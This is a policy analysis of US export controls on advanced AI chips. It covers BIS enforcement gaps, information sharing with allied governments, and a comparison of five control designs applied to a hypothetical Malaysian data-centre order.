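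The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published in May, found weaknesses in how BIS identified high-risk shipments, recorded the results of checks and followed up on violations. If BIS does not record the result of a visit properly, the next licensing officer cannot use it, and the visit is largely wasted. The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and BIS accepted four of its six recommendations. In June, the same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce controls for China and Hong Kong.

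### Sharing intelligence between departments

Licence reviewers can get intelligence about a buyer from reports on BIS's classified site and from material BIS sends by classified email before the departments meet to settle a dispute. They can also get it from the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which have non-voting representatives on the Operating Committee.

So reviewers are most likely to see all the evidence after they have disagreed. Suppose BIS has a classified report that a director of the Malaysian cloud company used to work for a Chinese server maker. If no department objects within 30 days, the committee never discusses the application, and the Defense Department may never learn of the report.

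BIS suggested to GAO that documents uploaded to BIS's system could pass automatically to the Defense Department's, and that all reviewers could use a single portal for classified material. BIS's 2025 budget request included $3.5 million, less than 2% of its funding, to start modernising its systems. But BIS also said that adding functions to the Defense Department's system was that department's job, so the changes depend on two departments' budgets. A cheaper first step would be to flag each application that has a classified report, so that reviewers with clearance know to ask for it.

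The departments also jointly decide which companies go on the Entity List. A majority of the committee can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Although these rules favour caution, senior officials can still delay a listing. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wrote that BIS had added no companies since 9 October 2025, and cited press reports that more than 100 flagged companies had yet to be listed. She also asked whether the committees that settle licence disputes were still meeting regularly. If they were not, no committee would have been available to resolve contested applications, regardless of the deadlines in the regulations.

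### The rule that BIS did not write

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council (the president's security staff) had written its November 2026 rule but did not explain why.

Treasury has relevant expertise. It runs financial sanctions, many of which depend on who owns a company, and it receives banks' reports of suspicious payments. Applying a rule about which Chinese firms are behind a data centre's customers requires both kinds of knowledge.

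Politics may also explain this. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, which included Commerce's handling of Megaspeed. The White House may have wanted someone other than BIS to draft the rule, and BIS may have wanted exporters to know that it wasn't the author. In March, Commerce had withdrawn its own draft of a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips, according to *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Both cases suggest that BIS has lost control of chip policy, but two cases are too few to prove it.

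BIS staff still have to administer the rule, which means processing the licences that data centres need by 17 February and answering exporters' questions, such as whether to add up the computing power of unrelated Chinese customers. Staff who did not draft the text can ask Treasury or guess the answers. The drafters could give BIS a contact and a written record of the evidence behind each limit and the alternatives they rejected. For example, they would record why they set a limit of 12,000,000 TPP rather than half or twice that.

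### Where to put the analysts

BIS could get better analysis from a joint unit of several agencies, a technical team of its own, or researchers outside government.

A joint unit is most useful for investigating a company when each agency has only part of the information about it. For the Malaysian cloud company, BIS would supply the licence file, customs officers the shipping records, Treasury the bank reports and the intelligence agencies whatever they know about its directors. An analyst might then notice that, two days after each order, the company paid for its servers with money from a Shanghai firm. The United States already has joint bodies for export cases, including the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments set up in 2023. These bodies mainly coordinate investigations, so a unit that estimated total smuggling or identified new smuggling routes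 would have a different role.

Such a unit could easily produce work that nobody can use. BIS's licensing officers process applications in an unclassified system, so a secret report on the buyer may never reach them in a usable form. The unit would need to include an unclassified instruction with the report, such as to ask the company for its bank statements. Agencies also tend to send junior staff to joint units and keep their best sources to themselves, so the unit's head would need the right to demand records from the agencies.

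Most technical questions can be answered without secret sources. BIS's own engineers could check a chip's specifications, a foundry's transistor count or a data centre's power supply on the day an application arrived. Kessler's request comes to about $308,000 for each new technical position, so a team of 15 would cost $4.6 million a year, or 2% of the 2026 budget. Recruiting the engineers would be harder than funding them, because chip companies offer experienced engineers several times a federal salary. In June 2026, senators from both parties proposed getting technical advice from new advisory committees instead, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026). BIS would still need staff to review each day's applications, because committees can only advise on matters such as definitions.

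Outside researchers have done better than BIS on some large questions, such as Huawei's 2025 output, and they published their methods, so others could correct them. But they have no access to licence files or serial numbers. Some also take money from people with a stake in the policy.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, favours building up BIS itself in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, with more staff, better supply-chain analysis and a larger Office of Technology Evaluation. This is probably the right place to start. A small technical team would help with licences, limits and investigations, and without one BIS could not judge what a joint unit or an outside researcher told it. With that team in place, BIS could pay two outside groups to estimate the same quantity separately and have its engineers find out why the answers differed.

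### What other governments can see

CSIS also wants BIS to post officials in chip-smuggling hubs and to arrange data sharing and joint investigations with the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. Hong Kong is an unlikely partner because its government says it enforces only UN sanctions. Other governments could help a great deal, but their own laws determine what information they collect.

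| Government | What it can learn best | Main source | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Intermediaries and payments | Customs permits, police inquiries | Chips sold by local firms but shipped elsewhere |
| Malaysia | Chips passing through or leaving | Advance notices, customs searches | Misdescribed goods |
| Taiwan | Who orders advanced chips | Foundries, export permits | Customers hidden behind front companies |
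| Netherlands | Which Chinese plants get lithography machines | Licence applications from ASML | What a plant makes after delivery |
| Japan | Plans to move technology abroad | Reports and talks before a deal | Technologies not on its list |
| European Union | Licences that member states refused | Shared database | Each state investigates for itself |
| United Kingdom | Several departments' views of one application | Joint licensing unit | Little AI chip production to observe |

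Singapore controls exports, brokering and transhipment, in which goods change ships or planes on the way to another country. It says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but it will act against firms that use deception to evade them. Prosecutors therefore charged the three men in the server case with fraud, alleging that they lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. Such lying is an offence in Singapore regardless of US export rules.

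Singapore has also corrected a common misreading of Nvidia's accounts. Its government said that products physically delivered to Singapore made up only about 1% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, although customers billed there accounted for nearly a fifth. Anyone who used billing addresses to look for smuggled chips would have overestimated the number in the country by a factor of almost 20.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports advanced American AI chips from the country, or ships them through it, to notify the government at least 30 days ahead, even if the chips are not on Malaysia's own control list. Officers can use that time to look into the buyer. The requirement doesn't stop a smuggler who declares the servers as ordinary components, but it gives Malaysia a legal basis to act without proving that the chips were going to China.

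Taiwan and the Netherlands are closer to the producers than Washington is. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own restricted list, so Taiwanese firms need permission to supply them. Taiwanese officials can also speak directly to TSMC about a suspicious order, whereas BIS depends largely on TSMC's reports and on requests for its records. The Dutch government licenses ASML's more advanced DUV machines, and in September 2024 it took over Washington's licensing of two older models. Its files therefore show which Chinese plants applied for which machines. Combining Taiwan's information on orders with Dutch information on machines would improve estimates of China's chip output.

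Japan has the most structured system for talking to companies early. Since the end of 2024, firms have had to tell the economy ministry before they transfer certain sensitive technologies abroad, for example to build a factory with a foreign partner, even if the transfer would not normally need a licence. Officials discuss the risks and safeguards with the firm and can require a licence if they are still worried. The ministry learns about plans that would never appear in an ordinary application, and the firm can change the deal before signing it. But the ministry also promotes Japanese industry, so it needs staff who are willing to say no to firms it is trying to help.

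In the European Union, national governments issue the licences. They record refusals in a shared database and must consult any member state that refused the same sale in the last three years before approving it. This makes it harder for an exporter refused in one country to get a licence in another. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit brings trade, foreign and defence officials together to handle applications, while the country's tax and customs authority enforces the rules. A similar arrangement might help American reviewers who search three systems for information on one buyer, though Britain handles far fewer AI chips.

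Agreements between governments can also require buyers to report what they do with chips. BIS says its technology partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia include strong security conditions. Warren objects that BIS has since given G42, an Emirati AI company, licence-free access to advanced chips. Without licence applications, BIS no longer receives a statement of each sale's quantity and purpose, so it relies more on whatever reports the agreement requires.

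### Why governments hold back

In September 2025, three months after the joint inspection of Megaspeed, Singapore asked the United States for help with its own inquiry and, by its account, received only a limited amount. The Justice Department's criminal investigation may partly explain this. US law keeps grand jury evidence secret, and prosecutors generally need a court's permission to give it to foreign investigators. Prosecutors may also have worried that information would leak to the suspect. Singapore probably found the limited help frustrating, since it was facing American criticism over diversion.

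The November rule may have made that frustration worse. It describes Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries as high-risk but gives no country-by-country evidence, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. BIS may have withheld the evidence to protect investigations, but a government that doesn't know which companies or ports caused the problem can't do much to fix it.

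Commercial interests also make producers' governments cautious about sharing information. If the Netherlands shared every ASML license application, American officials would see the Chinese orders of a company that competes with American firms for some customers. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes even more directly with two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. The Dutch and Japanese governments could worry about disclosure even if they trust BIS to keep secrets, because Congress can demand and publish BIS's files.

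The usual forums help only a little. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block decisions. Taiwan does not belong to it. BIS has therefore sought commitments in trade agreements, and says these agreements require several partners to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement. But a country that signed mainly to avoid tariffs may do no more than its agreement requires.

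Sharing information with other governments also requires staff in Washington. BIS had an International Policy Office to work with allies on export controls, but by April 2026 it was completely vacant, according to TTNews. Warren has asked whether BIS has stopped its employees from holding routine discussions with trading partners.

Governments could share much more if they exchanged serial numbers instead of case files. If Malaysian officers find chips in a mislabelled shipment, they could send the serial numbers to BIS, which could ask the manufacturer for the first buyer's name and pass only that name back. BIS could also send Malaysia the serial numbers of chips missing from approved sites. Neither side would have to reveal an informant, an order book or a grand jury's evidence.

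## Comparing control designs by the information they need

Serial numbers help an office after chips have gone missing, but the information it needs before a sale depends largely on how the control works. Banning one class of chip requires little more than the chip's data sheet, the destination and the identity of the buyer's ultimate parent company, while approving a sale with conditions on the buyer's own customers requires facts that only the buyer has.

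Since late 2024, US officials and legislators have written rules or bills for five designs: caps on each country's chips, licences for risky destinations, pre-approved data centres, conditional sales to China, and a ban set by Congress. They are easiest to compare by applying each one to the same chip order.

### The order

The Malaysian cloud company wants 2,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor.

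- **Computing power:** 2,000 × 15,832 = 31,664,000 TPP.
- **Price:** $60 million, at an assumed $30,000 per chip.
- **Income:** up to $8.6 million every 90 days, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

The application looks the same whether the company is honest or a front. If it is honest, Malaysian investors own it and it rents its chips to local banks and universities. If it is a front, a firm in Shanghai secretly controls it through nominees and plans to ship the chips to China.

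### Country tiers with caps

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to judge applications by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the buyer agreed to. Buyers in 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Britain, would have faced few limits. Buyers in Macau and the D:5 countries would have faced near-certain refusal. Every other country, including Malaysia, would have had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s.

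The order would have gone as follows:

1. The exporter checks whether the order is small enough to need no licence. The limit is 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or 1,699 H100s, so this order is 301 chips too large.
2. The exporter applies, and BIS checks the buyer's owners and purpose.
3. BIS adds the order to Malaysia's running total. It takes up 4% of the cap, and BIS would normally approve it if there is room.
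4. The cap has room for 24 orders of this size. BIS would refuse the 25th, however honest the buyer.

A cap limits the damage from mistaken approvals. If BIS approved the front, the front would get 2,000 chips, but all the fronts in Malaysia together could not get more licensed chips than the cap allowed.

The exception for small orders undid much of this protection, because those orders did not count towards the cap. Thirty shell companies buying 1,699 H100s each could have obtained 50,970 in a year, more than Malaysia's whole allocation, without applying for a licence. Anthropic supported the rule but asked BIS in 2025 to lower the limit on small orders because of smuggling.

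The running total also didn't account for smuggling after export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that BIS would count exports against each country's allocation from 1 January 2025. Chips exported to Malaysia and then smuggled to China would still have counted against Malaysia's allocation, so honest Malaysian buyers would have reached the cap sooner.

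Nvidia called the rule "misguided". Microsoft argued that the caps would drive countries towards Chinese suppliers. That is a reasonable long-term concern, but Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia in many countries soon. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 favoured partners, and the European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows how well the caps would have worked. But BIS left the rule's text in its regulations until November 2026, which caused the confusion over sales to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. Tech Times reported that the confusion may have let Chinese-owned firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months.

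The formal rescission removed most of the rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a licence exception connected with chip manufacturing.

### Licences for risky destinations

The November 2026 rule replaced the worldwide licence requirement with one that covers far fewer countries. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, as well as to the countries for which they needed one before the Diffusion Rule. The rule sets no cap, so BIS has to judge each order on its merits.

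For the 2,000 chips, BIS needs to know who owns the cloud company, whether the Johor site can run them and who will rent them. The exporter collects most of this from the buyer. BIS decides before shipment, within the usual 90 days, and the honest company could lose up to $8.6 million in rent while it waits. The separate control on remote access would apply only if the exporter knew that the company would rent more than 757 of the chips to Chinese-owned firms. It would not apply to the honest company, which rents to local banks and universities.

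An American cloud company could buy the same chips for the same building without a licence, as long as whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips reports the transaction. The exemption saves BIS a lot of work, and American companies have more to lose in a US court. But if a front company falsely claimed an American parent, the seller would file a report instead of an application, and BIS might discover the lie only after the chips had left.

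If the front applies under its own name, BIS may catch it while the seller still has the chips. If BIS misses it, the false statements void the licence, which helps prosecutors but does not recover the chips.

Front companies can also move to a country where AI chips need no licence. The rule lets the Commerce Secretary extend the licence requirement to more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. To choose the right country, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to notice a change in trade patterns early, perhaps from sellers' reports of first-time buyers.

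The rule is only three weeks old, so the evidence of its effects is mostly governments' reactions. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, and analysts expect the rule to slow its growth. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for guidance and support for affected companies.

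The requirement has already prompted Malaysia to look for information that BIS could use. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and enforcement agencies will help review past shipments.

Malaysia's cooperation has limits. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he had concerns about the data-centre restrictions. He would accept a US condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, but not similar conditions for companies from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about chip production, but he might also object if BIS licences required Malaysian cloud companies to refuse certain foreign customers.

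Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" and said it was discussing the details with US authorities (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It also said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

### Pre-approved data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also examine a company once, approve it as a validated end user, and then let exporters supply it without a licence for each order. The scheme originally covered companies in China and India. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended it to data centres in other countries where AI chips need a licence, except the D:5 countries.

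The Malaysian company would apply before placing its order. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS may ask for detailed information about an applicant's customers, security measures and compliance procedures. The company's owners and managers supply most of the information, but the Malaysian government must also assure the US government that the technology will be safe.

Once approved, the company could receive its 2,000 chips and later orders without further applications. The authorisation would let it move chips between its own approved sites, but not transfer them to another firm in Malaysia. This makes enforcement easier, because an unlicensed sale to such a firm would be a violation even if BIS never found out where the chips went next.

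A mistaken pre-approval is serious because it covers every later order. Suppose the front company orders 2,000 chips each quarter. BIS has four chances a year to catch it under ordinary licences, but only one under pre-approval unless it makes further checks. The table shows how many chips the front company would obtain in a year on average, assuming that BIS stops all later orders once it catches the company.

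| Chance of catching the front at each review | Chips lost with four licence reviews | Chips lost with one pre-approval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,723 | 6,400 |
| 50% | 1,875 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 499 | 1,600 |

These figures overstate the advantage of licences because they are based on the assumption that each review is independent. False papers that get past one officer will probably get past the next. A pre-approval review can also be much more thorough. If it caught 77% of fronts, it would do as well as four licence reviews that each caught half.

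BIS also has to keep its information up to date. If the Shanghai firm bought the company a year after approval, BIS's ownership checks would no longer be accurate. The scheme therefore includes reporting and reviews, and BIS can withdraw an approval, as it did for foreign-owned chip factories in China.

According to *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the Diffusion Rule would have split the scheme into "universal" and "national" approvals with their own quotas. Approved companies' chips would not have counted against the national caps. In return, the companies would have had to meet strict standards for ownership, staff and cybersecurity, including the US government's requirements for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data.

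Small companies find such standards hard to afford. If security and audits cost the Malaysian company $3 million a year, that would be 5% of the price of its chips. An operator with 100,000 chips could spend ten times as much, and that would be only 1% of the price of its chips. Microsoft, which can spread the cost over many sites, supported security standards while opposing the caps.

### Conditional sales to China

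The January 2026 terms for H200-class chips cover only China and Macau. The order therefore needs one change. Suppose the Malaysian company wants to put the 2,000 chips in a data centre in Shenzhen. The H100 is below both limits for case-by-case review, so BIS could approve the sale if it accepted the exporter's answers to the following:

| What BIS must know | Who supplies it | Can BIS check it before shipment? |
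|---|---|---|
| The chips are no more powerful than stated | An independent laboratory in the United States | Yes |
| At least 4,000 of the same chips have gone to US customers | The chip designer | Yes, from customers' purchase records |
| The sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them | The designer and the foundry | Partly |
| The buyer has no forbidden military or other use | The exporter and the buyer | Partly |
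| The buyer will keep barred parties from using the chips remotely | The buyer | No |

Washington can also collect its 25% charge because of the laboratory test. Most of the chips come from Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the country on their way to foreign buyers. The tariff on this order would be $15 million if customs valued the chips at the full $60 million.

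BIS learns nothing from the charge about how the buyer will use the chips. The charge may deter a marginal commercial buyer, but a military one would probably pay. It also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. At the same assumed price, the tariff on the 879,000 chips licensed for China would bring in about $6.6 billion, or 28 times BIS's 2026 budget. The money would go to the Treasury, but officials who wanted to refuse a large sale would still have to justify giving it up.

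If the buyer lies about its customers, BIS can void the licence, refuse future sales and put the buyer on the Entity List. But the 2,000 chips will still be in Shenzhen, and an inspector can visit only if the Chinese government agrees.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, called the terms unenforceable in January 2026. He is probably right about remote use, but the volume limit and the laboratory test are much easier to enforce because the evidence is in the United States.

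Sales so far provide little evidence of how well the terms work. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had told agents the H200 could not enter the country, and Nvidia's general counsel testified that the company shipped relatively few. The charge, the customer checks or Beijing's preference for Chinese chips could explain the low sales. BIS could distinguish between these explanations by asking each buyer that withdrew which term it rejected.

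### A ban set by Congress

All four designs so far leave the decision to the executive branch, which can loosen its own rules. The AI Overwatch Act would limit that freedom. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would have given Congress 30 days to review chip licences for China and a way to block them, much as it can with arms sales.

The text in the defence bill seems to work differently. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) carries a summary from Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor, which describes three main controls:

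- Commerce may not allow exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- Before it licenses less advanced chips for these countries, Commerce must certify to Congress that the exports will not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity, break end-user or end-use rules or give unauthorised parties remote access.
- Exporters need licences, and Commerce may not give blanket approvals.

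Banks's summary does not mention a congressional veto. It also describes a national strategy that Commerce would have to write.

The Act would not affect the 2,000 chips for Johor if the buyer is what it claims to be, because Malaysia is not a country of concern. If the chips were going to Shenzhen, the certification would apply. An order from Shenzhen for 2,000 B200s would fall under the ban, which covers Blackwell-class chips according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

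Much of the certification repeats the January terms, which Banks says already included the main ideas of his earlier GAIN Act, a bill that aimed to put American buyers first. In January BIS required exporters to certify the facts to BIS, whereas the new Act would require Commerce to certify them to Congress, so officials would have to answer for a false statement by a buyer in Shenzhen. They would have a strong reason to check but no new way to see who logs in to the chips, so a cautious official might refuse every sale.

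The ban itself requires much less information. BIS can read a chip's class from its data sheet, and the buyer's promises don't affect the decision. Smugglers and front companies would remain a problem, so BIS would still need everything it uses to trace chips through third countries.

A limit set in law is also harder to revise. This protects it from lobbying and trade talks, but chips may improve faster than Congress can act. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the ban would last at least until the end of June 2028. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, so the chips will be more than four years old by then. By comparison, the H200 was just over two years old when BIS eased its controls in January 2026.

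Former congressman Todd Tiahrt argued against the chip measures in the defence bill in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), saying they would harm the chip industry. A ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China may cost chipmakers little immediately, since Washington does not currently allow those sales, but chipmakers would lose the chance to persuade the president to allow them.

As of 9 December 2026, the Act was part of the negotiated defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, with support from both parties. The president would then have to sign it.

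### The five designs compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the order and the reactions so far.

| Design | Information needed | Staff time | Cost to honest buyers | Room for evasion | Effect on allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country caps | Each large buyer's owners and purpose; a running total for each country | Medium | Refusal once the cap is full | Large for small orders, limited by the cap for others | Bad: ranks friendly governments in public |
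| Licences for risky destinations | Owners, site, customers and purpose for every order | High, and grows with trade | Delay, up to $8.6 million in lost rent on this order | False American parents; moves to unlisted countries | Bad for the five countries, slight elsewhere |
| Pre-approved data centres | The whole company's owners, customers and security, kept up to date | High at first, then lower | Expensive security, but fast deliveries | Small at first; grows if reviews lapse | Good for governments willing to give assurances |
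| Conditional sales to China | Chip specifications, US sales, foundry capacity, remote users in China | High if BIS checks the answers | The 25% charge, testing and customer checks | Large after delivery | Awkward: Washington sells to China while asking allies not to |
| Ban set by Congress | Chip class, destination, ultimate parent | Low for decisions, high for investigations | None outside the banned countries | Smuggling and rental | Slight, unless Washington presses allies to match it |

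Caps and pre-approval work well together because a company that outgrows its country's cap has a reason to accept the inspections that come with pre-approval. The Diffusion Rule combined them this way. Licences for risky destinations can also lead to pre-approval, if BIS moves buyers with a good record into the faster scheme.

### When the office is short of staff

Licences for risky destinations are the first design to strain staff, because every order creates work. Suppose each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects places four orders a year, and American companies, which are exempt, run half the projects. BIS would receive 234 applications a year. One or two people could process them at its 2023 average rate, but checking a cloud company's owners and customers takes far longer than reviewing a routine machine part. If each case took ten times the average, BIS would need about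 13 people, or 6% of its licensing and rule-writing staff, for Malaysia, which is only one of the five countries.

A shortage of licensing officers is easy to notice because applications pile up, honest buyers complain and their governments raise the delays with Washington. The greater danger is a shortage of reviewers in the other departments, whose silence counts as no objection. An overworked reviewer at the Defense Department can let a front company's application through without reading it.

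Failures of pre-approval are harder to notice. If BIS cancels its follow-up visits, chips keep arriving at companies it last examined years ago, and no one has a reason to complain. BIS could prevent this by making each approval expire after two years unless it completed a new review. If it then had too few reviewers, shipments would stop rather than continue unchecked, and the companies would press Congress to fund the reviews.

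Conditional sales to China also appear to be working even when nobody checks them, because every file contains the right certificates and BIS can approve it quickly. A small office should therefore avoid conditions it lacks the staff to verify, or limit such sales to a quantity it could accept losing.

Caps depend less on an office's capacity, because it can tell when a country has reached its limit by adding up licences. A ban is the simplest control to apply, since officers can reject an application on the data sheet alone, but a shortage of investigators would make smuggling easier.

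### When the office is short of data

Poor information weakens conditional sales more than any other control design. To learn who is using 2,000 chips in Shenzhen, BIS would need log-in records from the buyer and a way to check them. Both depend on people in China who may have reason to refuse, so adding officers in Washington would not help.

Pre-approval is the next most exposed, because one wrong belief about a company affects all its orders. BIS can reduce the risk by approving only part of an order at first. It might approve the Malaysian company for 500 chips, inspect the site after six months and then allow the other 1,500. If the company were a front, BIS would have put 500 chips at risk instead of 2,000, and the inspection would provide better evidence than anything in the application. An honest company would lose some income while it waited, but less than if BIS held up the whole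 order.

Hidden owners are a problem for ordinary licences too, but each mistake affects only one order. BIS can also refuse a licence until the buyer proves who its owners are, so the applicant bears the consequences of missing data. That is fair to a large company with good records but hard on a new one in a country with a weak company register.

A cap requires the least information about individual buyers, but BIS would still need an accurate total, so it would have to count small orders too. Sellers could report these orders without waiting for a licence. If 30 new companies in Malaysia each bought 1,699 chips, BIS would see the orders and could stop the next shipment while it found out who was behind the companies.
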